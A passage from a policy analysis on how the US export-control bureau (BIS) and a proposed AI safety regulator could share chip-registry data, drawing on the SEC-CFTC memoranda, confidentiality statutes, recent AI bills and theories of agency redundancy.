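Section 705 of the Defense Production Act would apply if the government collected safety data under that law, as BIS planned in 2024. When a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not disclose its answers unless the President or a delegate finds that withholding them is contrary to the interest of the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule can go to prison for up to a year. The section does not specify whether giving the answers to another agency counts as disclosure, so a careful lawyer would want a formal finding first. Section 705 also expires unless Congress renews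 it, so anyone relying on it should check that it is in force.

The Trade Secrets Act covers both agencies, whichever law they use to collect the data. A federal employee who discloses confidential business information without legal authorization commits a crime and can be imprisoned and fired. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that an agency's regulation can provide that authorization only if Congress gave the agency the power to issue the regulation. An agreement between the agencies to share data would need authorization from a statute or such a regulation.

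The Paperwork Reduction Act is more permissive. It lets an agency share information it has collected with another agency, and lets the White House budget office direct it to do so, unless another law forbids the exchange. The act therefore cannot override the limits in the Export Control Reform Act or section 705. When information is shared, employees of the receiving agency face the same penalties for unlawful disclosure as employees of the agency that collected it.

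Congress avoided most of these problems for select agents by requiring the exchange in the statute. A law that creates a safety regulator could do the same by specifying which fields each agency must send the other and how often.

### Whether companies will tell the regulator less

Critics can object that companies will be less open with a safety regulator if an enforcement agency also reads their answers. Suppose a cloud provider discovers that a customer in Malaysia has a Chinese parent company and has been renting 900 H100s without a licence. If the provider mentions this while explaining a safety problem to the regulator, it may give BIS the evidence for a penalty. Its lawyers would probably advise it to answer only the question asked.

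The objection is stronger for information that companies volunteer than for chip counts. A chip count is either right or wrong, and a company that falsifies it risks prosecution whether or not the registries are linked. But the regulator also needs companies to volunteer doubts, near misses and security weaknesses, and a company can leave those out without writing anything false.

Supporters can reply that the law can limit how BIS uses the answers, and two existing systems show how. Pilots and other aviation workers can report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration's rules prevent it from using those reports to punish the workers, except in cases of accidents or crimes. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act generally prevents agencies from taking enforcement action based solely on a company's incident report to CISA,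 though an agency can still act on evidence it finds elsewhere.

For chips, Congress would have to set the limit. The Export Control Reform Act already requires other agencies to pass on information relevant to enforcement, and an agreement between BIS and the regulator would not override that duty. The limit should cover only what companies volunteer about safety and security, and leave the event records available for enforcement. If it also covered chip numbers, sites and customers, a smuggler could report a diversion to the safety regulator and then claim that BIS may not use the report.

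The Select Agent Program offers some evidence on how companies might behave without such a limit. It can refer violations to investigators, who can fine a laboratory up to $500,000 for each one. Laboratories have still filed almost 3,600 reports of releases since 2003, so enforcement has not stopped them from reporting. But nobody knows how many releases went unreported, and laboratories can also miss their own problems. One Defense Department laboratory shipped live anthrax to nearly 200 others over 12 years before anyone noticed.

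## Writing the memorandum and choosing a lead agency

In a memorandum of understanding, two agencies agree in writing how to divide work and share information. BIS could sign one with a safety regulator as soon as the regulator existed. The memorandum could name the official who answers questions about missing chips, set a deadline for answering, and list the data fields each agency will send the other under its existing powers. It could not give either agency a power that Congress has withheld.

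A recent example is the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), which two US market regulators signed on 11 March. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the stock and bond markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission oversees futures and many other derivatives. The memorandum creates no binding obligations and gives nobody a right to enforce it. Each agency decides for itself whether to share any piece of information, and either can leave on 30 days' written notice.

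Companies usually cannot rely on a memorandum between agencies. Suppose BIS and a safety regulator agree in a memorandum to count packaged chips, but a BIS regulation still requires a count of the separate pieces of silicon inside them. A company that counted packages would violate the regulation, and the memorandum would probably not protect it in court. The agencies should therefore put any rules companies must follow in a regulation and use the memorandum only for their own conduct.

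### Clauses for a compute memorandum

The SEC and CFTC text is a useful model for which subjects to cover, but it sets few deadlines. The last column of this table lists firmer terms that the chip registries could use.

| Clause | SEC and CFTC, 2026 | Suggested terms for chips |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Terms taken from existing statutes; product definitions left to later joint work | A dated list of covered hardware, with the packaged chip as the unit |
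| Notice of changes | Advance notice "to the extent practicable" | 60 days before a threshold or list changes, or the same day in an emergency |
| Response times | Data on request, with no number of days | Two working days for a suspected diversion, ten for other questions |
| Disputes | The two chairmen or people they choose | Ten days for staff, ten for agency heads, ten for a named official above them |
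| Performance | No measures | Figures published every quarter |
| Review | "Periodically" | After one year, then every two years |

The notice should include an estimate of the information the other agency would lose. If BIS planned to raise its licensing limit for restricted companies, such as those with Chinese parents, it would tell the safety regulator how many large customers would stop applying for licences. The regulator could then ask cloud providers for the information those applications would have provided before the change took effect.

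Companies also need an answer while a dispute continues. If the agencies disagree about whether a new chip is "functionally equivalent" to a listed one, the memorandum could have both of them record the chip until the disagreement is resolved. Recording it is the safer default because the agencies can later delete a few unnecessary records but cannot easily reconstruct missing ones.

Published averages can hide the cases that matter most. If an agency answers 90 questions in two days each but takes 90 days to answer each of ten questions about possible diversions, the median is two days and the average is about 11. Neither figure would show the three-month delays, so the agencies should also publish the age of the oldest open case and the number of chips that remain unexplained.

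Two provisions in the SEC and CFTC memorandum are worth copying. An agency that receives confidential information may use it in an enforcement case, but must notify the agency that supplied it, beforehand if feasible. And when the two examine a company together, each treats what the company provides as its own information rather than as information shared by the other. BIS and a safety regulator could similarly inspect a data center together, with each collecting the chip numbers under its own authority. If each had the authority to inspect the site, this would avoid some of the legal limits on passing records between them.

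### How two market regulators divided derivatives

The SEC and CFTC have had to coordinate since Congress divided the swaps market between them in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on a price, an interest rate or an event. The CFTC oversees most swaps. The SEC oversees "security-based swaps", which depend on a single security or loan, a narrow index of securities, or certain events at the companies that issue them. A bank that sells one swap on a broad stock index and another on a single company's shares therefore deals with both regulators, even if the two contracts work in the same way.

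| Date | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Congress divides swaps between the agencies | Two sets of rules and two reporting systems |
| 2012 | The agencies jointly define the products | Shared definitions, which newer products have since strained |
| December 2019 | The SEC suspends enforcement of parts of its reporting rules | Companies report both kinds of swap in broadly the same way |
| May 2022 | Companies finish adopting the CFTC's revised data rules | The CFTC's specification also becomes the basis for most SEC reports |
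| March 2026 | The agencies sign a new memorandum | It replaces one from 2018 |
| June 2026 | The agencies request comments on definitions and reporting | No rule changes yet from the requests themselves |

The 2019 step, which did the most to reduce differences in reporting, was a statement by the SEC rather than a joint agreement. The CFTC and SEC's *Joint Request for Comment on Swap and Security-Based Swap Data Reporting* (2026) explains that the SEC said it would temporarily not treat certain departures from its rules as grounds for enforcement. The SEC wanted to spare companies the cost of building systems for requirements that had no match in the CFTC's rules. It understands that the whole market has relied on this relief.

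When two agencies have authority over the same matter, the lead agency is the one whose decision or form governs. In practice, the CFTC became the lead agency for the reporting format because the SEC stopped insisting on its own. A new safety regulator could defer to BIS in the same way, accepting its product codes and processing-performance figures for chips while keeping its own questions about training.

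The SEC has extended this temporary relief to November 2029, almost ten years after announcing it, and its own rules still differ from the CFTC's. For some trades on an electronic platform, the CFTC requires the platform to report, while the SEC's rule requires one of the trading parties to do so. If the relief ended without a new rule, companies would have to rebuild reporting systems designed around it. A chip regulator that grants similar relief should set a date for writing it into a regulation.

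Following one agency's format also spread that format's problems. The CFTC requires up to 128 data elements for a swap. The two agencies now think the complexity of their systems may have contributed significantly to inaccurate, incomplete and late reports. If BIS's chip form required too much information, a safety regulator that copied it would probably receive worse data too.

The joint definitions have lasted longer than the relief but have not settled every case. In a request published in the Federal Register (2026), the agencies asked how to classify new products, including event contracts, which pay out according to whether something happens. An older difficulty is that a broad stock index can temporarily become narrow, which would move a swap on it from the CFTC to the SEC. The agencies adopted tolerance and grace periods for such changes. The chip registries could face a similar problem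 with a data center that repeatedly crosses a threshold. They could keep it registered for a fixed period after its computing power fell below the threshold, so that replacing a few servers would not remove it from the record.

The SEC and CFTC had signed earlier memoranda in 2004, 2008 and 2018, according to FedScoop's *New SEC, CFTC pact could accelerate existing data-sharing practices*, but these did not end the friction between them. In the SEC's press release, reprinted in Newsfile's *SEC and CFTC Announce Historic Memorandum of Understanding Between Agencies* (2026), SEC Chairman Paul Atkins complained of decades of "turf wars" and duplicate registrations. He had a reason to stress the old problems because he was promoting the new memorandum, but the agencies' requests for comment also describe unresolved differences.

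Lawyers disagree about how much the latest version of the memorandum will change. One former SEC enforcement attorney told FedScoop that he expected more automated data sharing and fewer one-off requests. John Hunt, a lawyer who has dealt with both agencies for decades, said the memorandum "hardly says anything." The text supports Hunt's view of the agencies' obligations, since it doesn't require either one to share anything. But the agencies created a joint team with a leader from each side, and that may matter more than the wording if the leaders have the time and authority to settle disputes.

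### Stronger tools than a memorandum

Two agencies can issue a regulation jointly. A joint rule binds companies, and neither agency can quietly abandon it, but neither can easily change it alone. The SEC and CFTC took two years after the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act to produce their joint definitions.

A more recent joint rule shows that a common identifier can be lost in the negotiations. The Financial Data Transparency Act of 2022 required financial regulators to set common data standards. The SEC announced them in June 2026, more than three years later (Traders Magazine, *SEC Establishes Joint Data Standards*, 2026). But *US regulators remove FIGI proposal from joint FDTA rules* (Natale and Malakian, 2026) reports that the final rules omit an earlier proposal for a common identifier for financial instruments. If a joint rule on chip reporting left out the chip number, investigators would have two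 similar forms but no reliable way to trace a chip from one to the other. Congress should therefore require the chip number in the statute.

A joint chip rule would also usually take longer to issue than a rule from BIS alone. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most ordinary rulemaking procedures, including the requirement to take comments before a rule takes effect, so BIS could impose the November 2026 rule on remote access immediately. A safety regulator would normally have to publish a proposal and consider comments first. Joint rules would suit identifiers and units, which should rarely change, but not a control that BIS may need to tighten within days.

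Mondaq's *Harmonizing The Divide* (2026) explains alternative compliance, under which a company that follows one agency's rules can satisfy the other's. The SEC and CFTC asked in June what should make two requirements "substantially similar": their scope, their objectives, their results, or the agencies' powers to supervise and enforce. The choice would matter for chips. BIS and a safety regulator might both require a data center to identify its customers, so the requirements would have similar scope. Their objectives would differ, because BIS wants to find restricted companies and the regulator wants to find anyone who can train a powerful model. If the test were based on objectives, following one agency's rule would not satisfy the other's, even if the customer log contained every fact both agencies needed.

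The agencies also need the legal power to accept each other's rules. Dodd-Frank limits the SEC's and CFTC's power to grant exemptions for swaps, and the two market regulators asked how they could work within those limits. One idea was "notice registration", in which a company already registered with one agency would presumably register with the other by sending a short notice. If BIS ever registered data centers, an operator on the safety registry could send BIS its site number instead of a second full application. Congress could allow this with one sentence of legislation, but a memorandum could not give a regulator a power it lacked.

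Congress could instead name a lead agency by statute or merge the registries. Either step would resolve more disputes but make both safety and export control depend more on one agency.

| Tool | What it requires | Whether companies can rely on it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum | Two signatures | Usually not | Either agency can leave |
| Joint rule | Authority at both agencies and agreement on one text | Yes | Slow to write and change |
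| Alternative compliance | A rule from the accepting agency, within its power to grant exemptions | Yes, within the rule's terms | The accepted report may be late or incomplete |
| Statutory lead agency | An act of Congress | Yes, through the lead's regulations | The lead may neglect the other purpose |
| Merged registry | An act of Congress, or perhaps an order if both agencies are in one department | Yes, if regulations require the single filing | One failure affects both purposes |

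### What S. 5616 meant by "lead"

The U.S. Senate bill S. 5616, which expired in January 2025, would have created an AI safety office partly to "lead interagency efforts to implement the requirements of this Act." Export controls come from a different act, so the office would not have led BIS's work on them.

The office would have had to coordinate with eight named bodies, including BIS, the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy. Its Under Secretary would have had to set up reporting procedures "in coordination with" the Under Secretary who runs BIS, but the bill did not specify what would happen if BIS disagreed.

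Suppose the office wanted cloud providers to collect the start and end dates of every foreign customer's rental, and BIS objected that this would burden American companies competing abroad. The bill listed the minimum information providers had to collect, plus anything else the two Under Secretaries considered appropriate. Because it named both officials, BIS could have argued that adding the rental dates required its consent, and could then have blocked the addition by refusing to agree.

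A dispute over how to report compliance might have ended differently. For reporting procedures, the bill required coordination, which usually means consulting another agency and considering its views, but not getting its permission. The office could probably have consulted BIS and then gone ahead, even though BIS could have had a veto over one line on a customer form.

The Commerce Secretary could have settled either dispute in practice, since both Under Secretaries would have worked in the department. But the bill didn't require either official to take a disagreement to the Secretary, and it set no deadline for a decision. It created a formal appeal only for a developer whose model the office had prohibited. The bill also gave the office one year to establish its reporting procedures, so BIS could have gained an advantage by delaying.

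The bill required the office to consult BIS about chip reporting, but it did not require BIS to consult the office before changing a control-list code or threshold. Because the bill used BIS's codes, BIS could have changed which companies the bill covered without telling the official who administered it.

To build working relationships, the bill would have required the head of each listed agency to assign at least one employee to the office for a year or more. An official from BIS could have explained why two similar products had different codes, or which export records were unreliable. But one employee could have done only a small share of the work, and BIS would have received nobody in return. The SEC and CFTC plan to look for opportunities to lend staff to each other, although their memorandum doesn't require any transfers.

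The staffing clause also contains what looks like a drafting error. It applies to an "Executive agency", which the bill defines by citing section 1015 of title 5 of the U.S. Code. The usual definition, in section 105, covers whole departments and independent bodies, not a bureau such as BIS. A court would probably have included BIS anyway, because the bill lists it and then adds "other Executive agencies". Still, a reluctant bureau could have used the mistake to delay sending staff.

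A better clause would give BIS 30 days to object in writing and let the office proceed if BIS did not reply. If BIS objected, the Secretary would have another 30 days to decide and would send the reasons to Congress. BIS would have to follow the same steps before changing a code or threshold that the safety law uses, except for urgent controls.

### The 2026 proposals and the Commerce Secretary

CAISI, the Commerce Department center that tests AI models, could sign a memorandum with BIS today, but a Commerce Secretary could reorganise CAISI and leave BIS without a partner. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that CAISI lacks formal authorization from Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the act on 4 June 2026 that would have given CAISI legal standing.

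The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office describes two coordination clauses. One would have required the Commerce Secretary to prevent the draft's AI testing programs from duplicating work by the Energy Department and private companies. The other would have made the Secretary of Energy and the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology joint leaders on international AI standards. Neither clause covers chip records, and the summary describes no role for the Bureau of Industry and Security.

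The safety provisions moved into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write regulations, receive incident reports and registrations, and license outside auditors. The Secretary would appoint this official, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Under S. 5616, the President would have appointed the Under Secretary with the Senate's consent, the same process used for the head of BIS. An official appointed by the Secretary may find it harder to oppose BIS in a dispute the Secretary will decide.

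The FRONTIER Act would also set 180-day deadlines for three sets of regulations. If the deadlines apply to final rules, they leave little time to negotiate with another agency. A 60-day comment period and a 90-day White House review would use 150 days, leaving 30 days to draft the rule, consult BIS and respond to comments. A memorandum signed in advance would help by identifying the people to consult.

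According to BillTrack50, the bill would let the Secretary suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would therefore control both emergency orders on models and, through BIS, chip exports. This could help in an emergency, because the same person could order a training run to stop and tell BIS to hold shipments to the data center.

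Two agencies under one Secretary can check each other's data, but they are less able to check the Secretary's policy. Lau and colleagues describe licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, though none had shipped. If a safety regulator in the department had thought those sales dangerous, it would have had to object to the Secretary whose department had approved them.

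The AI Kill Switch Act's regulator, in the Department of Homeland Security, could object to a Commerce decision without the Commerce Secretary's permission. But if Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refused to change a form, neither Secretary could order both sides to comply, and the dispute would go to the White House. A memorandum between the departments should therefore name a White House official to make the final decision and set a deadline for that decision. The memorandum between the SEC and CFTC names no such official, so a disagreement between their chairmen could last until one gave way.

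The way Congress divides work among committees may explain why coordination clauses are thin. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte's 269-page draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it into 11 bills. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, while the Foreign Affairs Committee handles export controls. A clause requiring BIS to send its shipment records to the safety regulator could send the bill to a second committee, which gives drafters a reason to leave the clause out.

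That difficulty may continue in the next Congress. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying in November against a special House panel on AI, to protect their own jurisdictions. Trahan was also rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte. Any 2026 bill not enacted by 3 January 2027 will expire, so its coordination clauses would have to survive a new draft and new committee assignments.

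### Whether two agencies are more reliable than one

Legal scholars Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi, in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), treat overlapping powers as a normal result of how Congress writes laws. They argue that agencies can often manage it through consultation, agreements, joint rules and direction from the White House. Merging agencies is politically difficult, and it can destroy expertise or move a conflict inside one agency, where the public cannot see it.

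In Recommendation 2012-5, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, encouraged agencies to adopt policies for coordination, publish agreements that affect the public, and evaluate the costs and results of coordination. This supports publishing the chip registries' memorandum and performance figures, except for details that would help smugglers.

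Political scientist Martin Landau made a different case for overlap in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). Engineers add duplicate parts so that a system keeps working when one fails, and Landau argued that government can benefit in the same way. If each of *n* agencies misses a diversion with probability *p*, and their failures are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is:

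**pⁿ**

If two agencies each miss 20 percent of diversions, and their misses are independent, together they would miss only 4 percent. Closing one of them for efficiency would raise that to 20 percent, five times as many.

Michael Ting questioned this reasoning in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003). Officials, unlike brake cables, can change their behaviour when they know there is a backup. In Ting's mathematical model, each agency chooses how much effort to make and may prefer to let the others do the work, so several agencies can perform worse than one. Duplication helps most when the agencies' preferences differ from those of the politicians who oversee them, and less when at least one agency shares the politicians' preferences.

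The following figures are invented, but they show how much depends on these conditions.

| Situation | Each agency misses | Every agency misses |
|---|---|---|
| One agency | 20% | 20% |
| Two agencies with independent failures | 20% | 4% |
| Two agencies, with half of each one's misses due to a shared cause | 20% | 11% |
| Two agencies that each make less effort | 50% | 25% |

A shared cause of failure could be a false report that a company sends to both registries. If such reports account for half of the diversions each agency misses, adding the second agency removes fewer than half of the undetected diversions. In the last row, two agencies do worse than one because each relies on the other. If the agencies fail independently, the second is worth having only if each still catches more than about 55 percent of diversions.

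Landau's argument is therefore strongest when the agencies use different evidence, for example when one uses customs records and the other inspects running chips. Ting's warning applies most to work that either agency could do, such as checking a large data center in Malaysia. It applies less to small diversions like the 80 missing chips in the earlier example, because BIS could not expect a safety regulator to pursue them.

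The coordination tools Freeman and Rossi describe can help with the problem Ting identifies, that each agency may leave work to the other, if they make each agency's work visible. A memorandum that records who inspected a site, and when, makes it harder for either agency to assume that the other inspected it. But coordination can also weaken the protection Landau sees in having two agencies check separately, if it leads both to rely on one source for a data center's chip count.

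### Dividing the lead

If a single agency led everything, its own mission could also crowd out the other agency's, even if it acted in good faith. BIS would have good reasons to assign its investigators to suspected smuggling instead of a data center in Virginia that had broken no export rule. If the safety regulator led, it would see the 80 missing chips as trivial.

Congress could reduce that risk by giving the lead agency a separate budget and separate performance measures for each purpose. It would be simpler, though, to divide the lead by the type of decision:

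| Decision | Lead | What the other agency keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Which products are in the common core | BIS | The safety regulator can keep a product that BIS removes |
| Cluster thresholds and site records | Safety regulator | BIS gets notice and can object |
| Chips missing abroad | BIS | The safety regulator can ask for a second review |
| Training by lawful customers | Safety regulator | BIS hears of any link to a restricted company |
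| Chip, site and company numbers | Both, by joint rule | Neither can change them alone |

Under this division, one agency decides where two answers would confuse companies, but both can look for missing chips and false reports. The division would not resolve cases that concern both agencies equally, such as a restricted company renting chips in Malaysia to train a dangerous model. In such cases, the memorandum should let each agency continue its own investigation and require agreement only on actions that could interfere with the other investigation, such as when to question the company.

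The second review also needs limits so that the agencies don't do all the work twice. Each year, the safety regulator could reopen 20 randomly chosen cases that BIS had closed, and BIS could do the same with the regulator's. If three of the 20 were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 15 percent, but the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 38 percent. Several years of reviews would narrow that range and help Congress judge whether the second agency's reviews found enough mistakes to justify their cost.
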